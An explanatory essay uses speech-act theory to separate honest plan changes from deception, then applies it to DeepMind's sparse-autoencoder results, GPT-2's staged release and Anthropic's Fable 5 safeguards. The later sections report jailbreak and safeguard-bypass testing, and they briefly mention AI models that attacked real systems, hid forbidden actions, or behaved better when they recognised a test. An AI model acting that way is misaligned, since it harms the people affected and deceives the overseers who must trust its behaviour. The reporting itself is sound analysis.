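# How to tell honest revision from deception when an organisation changes its stated plans

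## Facts, opinions, plans and commitments, and how each can be dishonest

Organisations often announce plans and then do something else. A company drops a technique it had praised, postpones a product, or rewrites a policy that its customers had taken as settled. AI companies do this often because they publish research directions, release dates and safety policies while the technology is still changing. Outsiders then have to work out whether the company learned something and revised its plans in good faith, broke a promise it had meant to keep, or never meant what it said. These can look identical from outside, because in each case the company announces one thing and does another some months later.

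"The company said it would do X" can describe a forecast, a statement of intention or a promise, and each gives people different grounds for complaint. Speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, provides terms for distinguishing them. In *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of Harvard lectures published in 1962, J. L. Austin pointed out that a person who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, later sorted such acts by their purpose and by the state of mind the speaker expresses.

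An invented case shows the differences. A laboratory is building a portable device that translates between doctors and patients. In March it announces that the device will use a technique called method A. A hospital reads the announcement and orders microphones that work only with method A. In June method A fails thorough testing by the laboratory, and the finished device uses method B. The laboratory could have worded its March announcement in at least five ways.

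| Kind of statement | The laboratory's words in March | What a sincere speaker has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "Our next product already runs on method A in the laboratory." | The belief that it does |
| Opinion | "We think method A is the right choice for our next product." | That view |
| Prediction | "Our next product will most likely use method A." | The belief that this is likely |
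| Plan | "We intend to build our next product on method A." | A present intention to do so |
| Commitment | "We promise that our next product will use method A." | An intention to keep the promise |

Searle calls the state of mind in the right-hand column the sincerity condition. A speaker expresses that state of mind even when he does not have it, which is why "I promise to come but I do not intend to" sounds absurd.

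A statement of present fact is false if it did not match the facts when it was made, and insincere if the speaker did not believe it. For example, an organisation's claim in March about what its device runs on is false if the device was running on something else at the time. Later events cannot change whether the claim was false or insincere.

An opinion is harder to fault. The June failure may show that the laboratory judged badly, but Austin treats bad advice as a different fault from insincere advice, and the same goes for opinions. The laboratory's opinion was dishonest only if the people who gave it did not hold it, say because they had already concluded that method B was better. (An honestly held opinion can still mislead listeners about how much checking lies behind it, and courts have a test for that.)

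Predictions and reports both express beliefs, and differ mainly in that predictions are about the future. A prediction can turn out wrong, but it can't be broken as a commitment can. When an organisation predicts its own conduct, such as a laboratory predicting which methods it will use, listeners will tend to hear a plan, because the organisation chooses what it does.

A plan here is a statement of what the speaker now intends, without a promise not to change it. Austin held that someone who says "I shall" without intending it at that moment is insincere, but he left open what exactly goes wrong if the person does not follow through. He put declarations of intention in the same broad class as promises and thought that they commit the speaker to something, but he conceded that the two perhaps do not belong together. Declaring an intention seems to create at least some duty to speak up if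 the speaker no longer has it.

A commitment binds the speaker to do something, so that others may rely on it. Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* summarises the rules for promising, and the essential one is that the words count as taking on an obligation. The promise is the only one of the laboratory's five wordings that can be broken.

Real announcements rarely fit neatly into one of these categories. A typical press release sentence, such as "Our next product will use method A", could be a prediction, a plan or a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses the example "You'll be more punctual in the future" to show that words alone do not determine what the speaker is doing with them. To work that out, one has to look at who asked, what they wanted to know, and whether the speaker could foresee that they would act on the answer.

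### Lies, insincere promises, broken promises and changes of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons it does not have is therefore not lying. The definition also allows a true statement to be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there.

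Austin argues that someone who makes an insincere promise, with no intention of keeping it, has still promised, though in bad faith. In his words, "our word is our bond". He gives the example of Hippolytus, who pleads in Euripides' play that his tongue swore but his heart did not. If that excuse worked, bigamists and people who refuse to pay their bets could use it too. So if the laboratory promised method A without meaning to use it, and then used method B, it both deceived the hospital in March and broke its promise in June.

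Whether an insincere promise is also a lie is a matter of dispute. Austin at first called it "perhaps misleading, probably deceitful and doubtless wrong" but no lie, though he later described the insincerity of a promise and of an assertion as the same. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, argues that it can be one, because nobody can promise to do a thing without also asserting that he will do it. In practice it helps to keep the names apart, because the evidence differs. To show that the laboratory lied about its prototype, one needs to know what was on the bench and what the speaker believed about it. To show that it promised insincerely, one needs to know what it intended, which is usually harder to find out. (Courts have their own test for this, under the name of promissory fraud.)

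An organisation can break a sincere promise or keep an insincere one. Suppose the laboratory promises method A in March, puts its best people on it, and gives up in June when the method fails. It has broken a promise but deceived nobody. Now suppose that in March it secretly means to use method B, which is cheaper, and promises method A only to win the hospital's order. In June method B turns out not to work, so the laboratory falls back on method A. The hospital gets what it was promised, but the laboratory still deceived it, much as Sartre's prisoner lied with a true sentence. A record of kept and broken promises is therefore a poor way to detect deception, because it would flag the first case and miss the second.

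The laboratory may instead have intended in March to use method A and changed its mind by July. If it only stated a plan, it has broken no promise. But if it promised the hospital that it would use method A, the change breaks that promise unless the hospital agreed to it. Organisations sometimes respond to a charge of promise-breaking by saying "We changed our minds", but that answers only a charge of deception.

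An organisation can also deceive without lying. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that her former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Similarly, the laboratory could say in March that method A had passed every test it had published, without disclosing two failures it had left unpublished. Staying silent can also deceive. If the laboratory drops method A in June but leaves the March announcement on its website until October, it doesn't lie in the traditional sense, because it makes no new statement. But it knowingly lets an announcement that was honest in March mislead people.

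A laboratory has no single mind, a complication that hardly arises in the philosophers' examples. The press officer who wrote the March sentence may have believed it while the chief engineer knew that method A was finished. If the engineer never saw the text, the laboratory was careless and perhaps nobody was dishonest. If the engineer approved it, the engineer deceived the public through a sincere colleague. Questions about what "the company" believed therefore need to be asked about particular people.

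### Promising while expecting to fail

Suppose the laboratory's engineers gave method A a one-in-five chance of success, and the laboratory promised it anyway, fully intending to try. Was the promise sincere?

The intention was there, but Austin says that a promiser must also "think what I promise feasible", and one chance in five is low. Marsili describes a similar case, in which a mechanic promises to repair a car by next week and intends to do his best, but believes the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. On Marsili's account, the mechanic is sincere in promising but insincere in asserting that the car will be ready, and that is enough for a lie, though not a textbook one. Marsili also surveyed 166 US residents online. Each read a short story in which a character called Coco promises not to drink, or to repair a car, and said whether Coco had lied. In some versions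 Coco neither intends to do it nor believes he will, and in others he lacks only the intention or only the belief. By Marsili's summary, people counted it as a lie when either was missing.

That answer looks too strict for ordinary life. People promise to quit smoking or to stay married for good, even though they know how often others fail. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Berislav Marušić (2013) argues that such promises pose a dilemma, because a person seems insincere if he doesn't believe he will succeed and irrational if he believes it against the evidence. Marušić's solution is that when it is up to a person whether to do something, his reasons for doing it help determine whether he can rationally believe that he will. A smoker therefore need not predict whether he will quit from the statistics alone, because the decision is his.

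D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, disagree, holding that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure usually withdraw the promise to act and promise to try instead. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, replies that when success is entirely up to us, a promise to try is always wrong because it disguises a choice as a matter of luck. A husband who promises to try to be faithful has left himself the option of being unfaithful. But the strict view, that people may promise only what the evidence indicates they will do, also has a problem. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, points out that under this view people should not be making many of their most important promises.

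For organisations the disagreement is less deep than it looks, because most technical promises contain two parts that can be separated. The laboratory can't decide whether method A passes its tests, any more than a mechanic can decide the state of an engine, so Marušić's defence of the smoker doesn't justify believing against the evidence about the tests. But the laboratory can decide whether to keep ten engineers on method A until December, and if it promises only to "try" to do that, his complaint about disguised choices applies in full. An honest laboratory whose method has a one-in-five chance of success could promise outright to keep the engineers on it until December, and promise to use the method if it passes the tests. The second promise is a conditional commitment, a promise to do something if a stated condition is met. The laboratory should also tell the hospital the odds, because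 the hospital hasn't seen the engineers' estimates, and Marušić notes in *Belief and Difficult Action* that promising in the face of such evidence risks misleading the person who receives the promise.

### What the laboratory owes once method A has failed

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the most useful account of what speakers owe to people who relied on them. He starts from a general duty not to mislead others about what one will do, and treats promising as a special case of it. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee) reproduces his principle against manipulation. Under that principle, it is wrong, without special justification, to get someone to act by raising an expectation one has no intention of meeting, when one can foresee that the person will lose significantly as a result. If the laboratory wanted the hospital to buy those microphones and never meant to use method A, it did wrong under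 this principle even if it never used the word "promise".

Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that other principles cover people who raised an expectation without such a scheme, and that for them a warning or compensation can be enough. A promise requires more under Scanlon's Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises gives in full. If someone deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that the person wants this assurance, and both understand what is going on, he must do it unless the other person consents to his not doing it or there is some special justification.

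The laboratory's obligations to the hospital depend on which wording it used. If its statement of present fact was true in March, the June failure doesn't oblige it to correct that statement. If the statement was false, the laboratory should correct it as soon as it finds out, and admit that it was wrong when made. An honest opinion or prediction creates little obligation, but if the laboratory knows that the hospital is about to spend money relying on one, it should say that its view has changed. If the laboratory stated a plan, it should warn the hospital promptly of any change, ideally before the hospital orders the microphones, and it may be responsible for the cost if the warning comes late.

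If the laboratory promised method A, it has to deliver it or ask the hospital to release it from the promise. A warning is not enough. Whether the failed test is a "special justification" for breaking the promise depends on what failed. If method A mistranslates drug doses, no sensible person would insist on it, though the laboratory should still expect to pay for the microphones. If method A works but costs more than method B, the promise is inconvenient, but that does not justify breaking it.

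An organisation can commit itself without writing the word "promise". Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, points out that Principle F can apply where nobody has promised anything, and quotes Scanlon's own paraphrase of a promise, "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." Suppose the hospital wrote in March to ask whether it could safely order the microphones, and the laboratory answered that it intended to use method A and that the hospital should go ahead. The answer is worded as a plan, but it gives the hospital an assurance that the laboratory knew it wanted. The same statement of intent would not bind the laboratory to somebody who read about it in a newspaper.

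Some critics find Scanlon's theory circular, because the laboratory's obligation to use method A depends on the hospital's expectation, which itself depends on the obligation. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace think that an existing social practice of promising has to supply the first expectation, while van Roojen argues that the theory can manage without one. The dispute matters little here, since on either view the person who received the assurance has the special claim. The friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one is more of a problem here. If the duty rests on expectation, he seems to owe nothing, and an organisation could shed its obligations by becoming notorious for breaking its word. That cannot be right, and Austin's plainer view, that giving your word binds you whether or not anyone believes you, handles the case better.

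### Why "we were iterating" is sometimes a good answer

Engineers run tests because they do not know the results in advance, so we should expect their plans to change. A laboratory that kept method A after it failed, just to look consistent, would be selling the hospital a worse device. If a laboratory's plans never changed, it would be either very lucky or not paying attention to its results. Anyone who hears a technical plan before testing has finished should treat it as provisional.

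An example that Searle borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe shows the limit of this defence. A man shops in a supermarket from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the man has to make his purchases match his list, whereas the detective has to make his list match the purchases. If both lists say "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word, but the man cannot correct his own by changing the shopping list at home.

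A company may change a plan it made for itself if it comes to prefer another. A promise is made to someone else, so a company that breaks one and then quietly edits it on its website is changing the record to match what it did. A statement about what already exists has to match the facts at the time. "We were iterating" can explain why a company's plans changed between March and June, but not why it reported in March that something existed when it did not.

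The laboratory may have an honest excuse for a false statement of fact, but it differs from the excuse for a changed plan. The engineers may have misread their records, or the prototype may have switched to a backup method without anyone noticing. In that case, the laboratory should say that it was mistaken in March and explain how the mistake happened. If it appeals to iteration instead, it skips that explanation and treats a mistake about what was true at the time as if it had been a plan.

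### Four questions for any case

1. What did the organisation say? This means the exact words, the date and the audience. It also means any escape clause (wording that names the circumstances in which a commitment stops applying) and any revision clause (wording that lets the author change the whole document later).

2. What did the speakers believe and intend at the time? The later failure is weak evidence on this. Budgets, staffing and private messages from March would reveal far more about whether the laboratory meant to use method A than anything that happened in June.

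3. What did they learn between the statement and the change? A failed test can explain a decision only if it came first. If the laboratory had moved its engineers to method B in February, the June results were not the reason, whatever the press release gives as one.

4. How did they tell people about the change? The laboratory might have written to the hospital the same week, quoted its own March wording and published the test results, or it might have altered a web page and waited for someone to notice. Neither settles the matter alone, since honest people can be slow and embarrassed, and dishonest ones can be prompt. What counts is how much more probable the behaviour is if the change was honest than if it was deceptive, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio.

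## Google DeepMind drops sparse autoencoders after negative results

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published disappointing results from a set of experiments with sparse autoencoders, a technique it had spent much of 2024 working on. In the same post, the team announced that it would put less work into the technique. Outsiders seldom see the evidence behind a change of plan in this much detail.

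A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Researchers would like to interpret these numbers, but a single unit in a network often seems to respond to unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate these unrelated things. It has many components, called latents, but must describe each list of activations using only a few of them, then rebuild the list from that description as accurately as it can. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one thing a person can name, such as profanity or a question mark.

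### What the team had said before

In 2024, the Google DeepMind team wrote in its first progress update that its "two main current goals" were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The word "current" left room to change this plan.

Ideally, the tool would break a model's activity down completely into clear concepts, including some that nobody had thought to look for. There were already public doubts about this. In the same year, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model much worse at predicting text. He estimated that it drops to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied there that "we just don't know how to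 evaluate SAE quality", and that his personal guess was that the tool could be useful anyway.

### The harmful-intent test

In the March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attempted the evaluation that Nanda had said was missing. Nobody has a list of the "true" concepts inside a model to check the latents against. The researchers therefore reasoned that if autoencoders were on the way to being valuable, they should already help with some task that people cared about for other reasons. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means telling from a model's activations whether the user wants help in doing harm. The detector had to work even when the request included a jailbreak, wording designed to stop a model from refusing.

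The team compared its autoencoder-based classifiers with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The autoencoder-based classifiers worked in much the same way, but on latents, and could use only one latent or a few dozen at most. The team did not expect them to beat the probe on prompts like those in the training data, but thought they might on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

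The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts given to a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks and included requests that only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two innocent disguises absent from the training set.

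The linear probe scored almost perfectly everywhere. The scores below are the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lower rows show how much its score fell when it used activations rebuilt by an autoencoder.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
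| Loss with the original autoencoder | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an autoencoder fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses were tiny on familiar prompts and much larger on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoders were discarding information that mattered there. Classifiers built on the latents had the same weakness. They could not fit even the training prompts with a single latent, but with about 20 they fit those prompts and did well on new ones of the same kind. They still did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which Smith and colleagues called "the opposite of what we predicted".

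Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, a latent for question marks was very good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the team realised that only its harmless collection contained questions. It cleaned up the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, and said in the post that this slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders.

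### The decision and what followed

The team announced in its post, "We are deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment and exploring other directions". It would keep autoencoders as a tool and was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also based the decision on known defects of the technique and on other groups' failures, including attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had meanwhile compared autoencoder classifiers with ordinary ones on a wide variety of datasets, and the autoencoder classifiers had rarely done better.

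In the post, the team also said it would next compare models with one another, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. It said it could return to sparse autoencoders if there was progress on their core defects.

On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went much further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, abandoning the larger ambition that autoencoders had served, the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team would now choose problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by concrete tasks. It answered the objection that this was giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, likewise reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

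The December account of the autoencoder decision agrees with the March one. The technique had some use, but it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The team also said it had learned little in the first months because it had tracked how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations without knowing what accuracy anyone needed. It then cited newer work by Anthropic, a rival AI company, which had wanted to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving better whenever it recognised a test. The best method was a simple adjustment to the activations, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. DeepMind's researchers admitted that a year earlier they would have predicted that autoencoders would make such a job easier.

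The team seems to have done what it said it would do. The December statement describes projects on reasoning models, one of which compared them with the models they were built from, as the team had foreseen in its March post. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the team's public collection of trained autoencoders, came out three weeks later. The team had said it was keeping the tool, so the release was not a reversal, though it might look like one to someone who remembered only the March headline.

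### Why an outsider can judge this one

The team had stated a plan and some hopes but had not promised anyone that it would keep working on sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had built on its tools, and a few may have chosen projects because DeepMind seemed committed to the area. The team owed them a warning if the plan changed, and its post gave them one, with reasons they could check.

The team's year of work on the technique is decent evidence that it took sparse autoencoders seriously in 2024. The team also had reason to want a positive result, which would have justified that year. Kantamneni and Engels describe the same desire in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They say "we really wanted SAEs to win" and recall that promising early results kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a strong simple method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-authored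 that study, so it is not a fully independent confirmation of the March results.

The results were directly relevant to the plan, since researchers have reason to work less on autoencoders if they cannot isolate a concept that safety work needs. It is harder to establish that the results came before the team's change of mind. The team reported its prediction together with the outcome, and outsiders cannot rule out that it had already lost interest privately and looked for a test that would fail.

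The team's behaviour after the first bad scores makes a pretext unlikely. It suspected that its autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the model's side of real chats, so it trained new ones from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. That improved the results, though fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The team also volunteered that its data cleaning may have favoured the probe. People who want a pretext for dropping a tool have little reason to try to improve it or to disclose such a flaw, while honest researchers do such things fairly often, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours honesty.

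The team itself raised a rival explanation, that it changed course because it needed to prove its usefulness to Google. It denied this and said it had a lot of autonomy. The denial is weak evidence, because a team under pressure would probably say the same. But pressure from Google would not change the probe's scores or make the 2024 plan insincere. At most, it would mean that the stated reason was incomplete.

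### Were the tests too narrow?

Several researchers thought the experiments could not support so large a change. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with every concept cleanly separated and nothing missing, might not have beaten the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, so its negative result counts against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders. Marks also complained of "bad judgement" in the field's choice of tasks. He would have accepted a test in which a person looks through the latents and uses their own understanding to choose which ones the classifier may use.

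Another commenter on the post thought the comparison was unfair. A linear probe is trained on examples that people have labelled "harmful", so it learns to detect the human concept. An autoencoder is trained without labels and may find the model's own concept, which could be slightly different. If so, the autoencoder would score worse in this comparison even though it described the model more accurately. A fairer test would be whether its latents predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

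The team replied that the harmful-intent test was only one factor. Autoencoders had also failed on several other tasks, defects kept turning up, and the few successes looked niche. The team said that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it "really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The size of the gap also mattered, because the team would have been content with a result that was worse but close. It conceded that it could have chosen much better tasks, and that its members disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment.

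Marks conceded in turn that many people probably did need to revise their views substantially, because they had valued autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. He had never expected that much himself, so he had less reason to be disappointed.

### An honest change can still be a mistake

Marks thanked the team for running the experiments but disagreed with its conclusions. The change was honest if the team believed the reasons it gave and acted on them, even if the decision was wrong. It may take years to find out whether autoencoder research was worth less than the alternatives. If somebody builds an autoencoder in 2028 that easily beats linear probes at spotting harmful intent, that would suggest the team gave up too early, but not that it misled anyone in March 2025. A team that dropped autoencoders on its employer's orders and made up a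 scientific excuse would have deceived people even if the technique later proved worthless.

Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal autoencoder should win on unfamiliar prompts. That weakens the experiment as an argument for the decision, because failing a test is stronger evidence against a tool when a good tool would clearly pass. Admitting this in the post announcing the decision was awkward, so it counts somewhat in favour of the team's honesty.

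Later work has not settled who was right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described autoencoders as "a valuable tool" and presented a new variety. But Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled, and that they can mostly study a network's own units directly. If Cammarata is correct, DeepMind was right to do less work on autoencoders, though partly for a reason it did not give.

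The broader December 2025 policy has critics too. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability by how well it performs on tasks compared with simple methods that never look inside the model, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on the policy asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team granted that undirected curiosity might yield the biggest breakthroughs and said some of the field should pursue it, but expected researchers to do too much of this work because they enjoy it. This is a disagreement about how to do science, and neither side needs to suspect the other of bad faith.

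### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026, for rather different reasons. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

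Lindsey points to changes in the models and in what safety work now requires. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning might miss more.

Outsiders can check much of this against the companies' published reports on their models and incidents. How far these developments caused the shift is harder to check, because an urgent need for new work would justify it whether the old programme was succeeding or failing. DeepMind's explanation is easier to check because its harmful-intent test could have favoured the old plan. But Anthropic's team, like DeepMind's, had described a research agenda without promising to stick to it, and it announced the change openly.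 One would expect an honest team in its position to shift emphasis and give plausible reasons, and nothing in the announcement points to deception.

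## AI models withheld or released after safety tests

Neither DeepMind's interpretability team nor Anthropic's had said beforehand what result would make it change course, so outsiders had to work out the reasons afterwards. Companies that hold back a finished AI model on safety grounds sometimes do say what would lead them to release it. Anyone can then compare the release with a condition the company wrote before it knew whether the result would suit it. But the condition has to be precise enough for people to tell whether it has been met, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly written vague ones.

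### GPT-2, withheld in February 2019 and released in November

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said "we are not releasing the trained model" because of concerns about malicious uses such as fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It gave researchers a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size.

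OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its one commitment about the future was to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". It did not say what evidence would lead it to release the full model. Some press coverage was less careful. The Guardian's headline was that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", which is stronger than anything in the announcement.

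In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions at intervals and watch what people did with each, while selected research partners studied the largest ones. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a scale of 10. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
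|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI published the promised discussion on 20 August, six days late by a strict count, with a report on its release strategy. It cited an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72% of one group of readers judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

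OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and summarised what it had learned in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not think this was good enough to use alone. For example, suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred comes from a machine. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five flags in six would be mistakes. In favour of release, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

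Most of these findings are reasons for caution. OpenAI did not claim that research had shown the model to be safe, which would have been hard to believe. The biggest change had happened outside the company. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and other groups had released larger models. OpenAI had said in February that others could reproduce its work and that it hoped only to gain time for discussion, and by November withholding the model could gain little more time.

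The company later made its plans look slightly more consistent than they had been. In November it wrote that it was continuing with its "original staged release plan", but that plan dated from May. In February it had promised only a discussion.

Critics suspected a publicity stunt from the first day. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from checking its results. OpenAI had also let some journalists try the full model before the announcement, which added to the suspicion. But after getting its headlines by 15 February, OpenAI spent the next nine months arranging studies with outside partners, and it published several results that made its eventual release look riskier. A company that wanted only publicity had no need to do either. OpenAI probably enjoyed the attention and was also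 honestly unsure what to do.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a similar accusation seven years later, over a model that could do much more damage. Without human help, Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, Anthropic gave these abilities as the main reason for withholding the model from the public. It instead offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to withhold the model. The decision was therefore the company's own, and it could later change it.

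In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the blogger Simon Willison quoted the key passage of the April announcement. Anthropic referred back to it nine weeks later in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.

| | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The release | "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" | Fable 5 is "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use" |
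| The condition | Progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" | Safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" |

Anthropic did not contradict itself by releasing Fable 5, because the words "do not plan" stated a plan and concerned a different model, Mythos Preview. That defence is weak on its own. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the different name would do little to reassure someone who worries about giving hacking tools to the public.

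Anthropic has a better defence in the rest of the April sentence, where it said its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale. Anyone who read that far knew that a public release was coming if the safeguards worked, but many people probably didn't. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release, which was true of Mythos Preview but easy to misread as applying to the whole class. "Eventual" also suggests a longer wait than nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* stressed how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

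#### What Anthropic tested in between

Fable 5's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or one aimed at copying Claude's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic had said in April that it would try new safeguards on an Opus model first. It seems to have done so, since it said in June that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber misuse and described Fable 5's safeguards as an extension of earlier ones.

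The tests mostly went well. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when the classifiers were on and nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. The most serious worry was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one despite having only a brief period for testing. Anthropic also reported this result, and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch the people using them.

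Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless requests that its classifiers blocked. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that count includes attackers as well as innocent users. Since few users are attackers, most of the interrupted sessions were presumably innocent, as with the GPT-2 detector. The rate also varied widely between users. A novelist might never trigger the classifiers, whereas a biologist would trigger them constantly, because Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests about biology and chemistry.

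#### Was the condition met?

Anthropic met the condition as worded in April, but that condition was easy to meet. The company had said it needed "to make progress" on safeguards, without naming a test or a score, and a company that works on safeguards for two months will almost certainly make some progress. The June paraphrase made the condition stricter, whereas one would expect a looser version if Anthropic had been changing the condition so that it could claim to have met it.

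It is less clear whether Fable 5 met the stricter version. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both new models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the order. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut the models off for everybody until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

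Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Amazon technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same material on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass did not release the "most dangerous outputs" that the April condition was about. Outsiders can repeat much of this comparison because the other models are public. Anthropic also trained a further classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

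The safeguards were strong, but a determined expert could still get past the outermost ones within days. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some of this. Calling the condition broken would be misleading, but its wording, "reliably prevent misuse", implied more certainty than anyone had.

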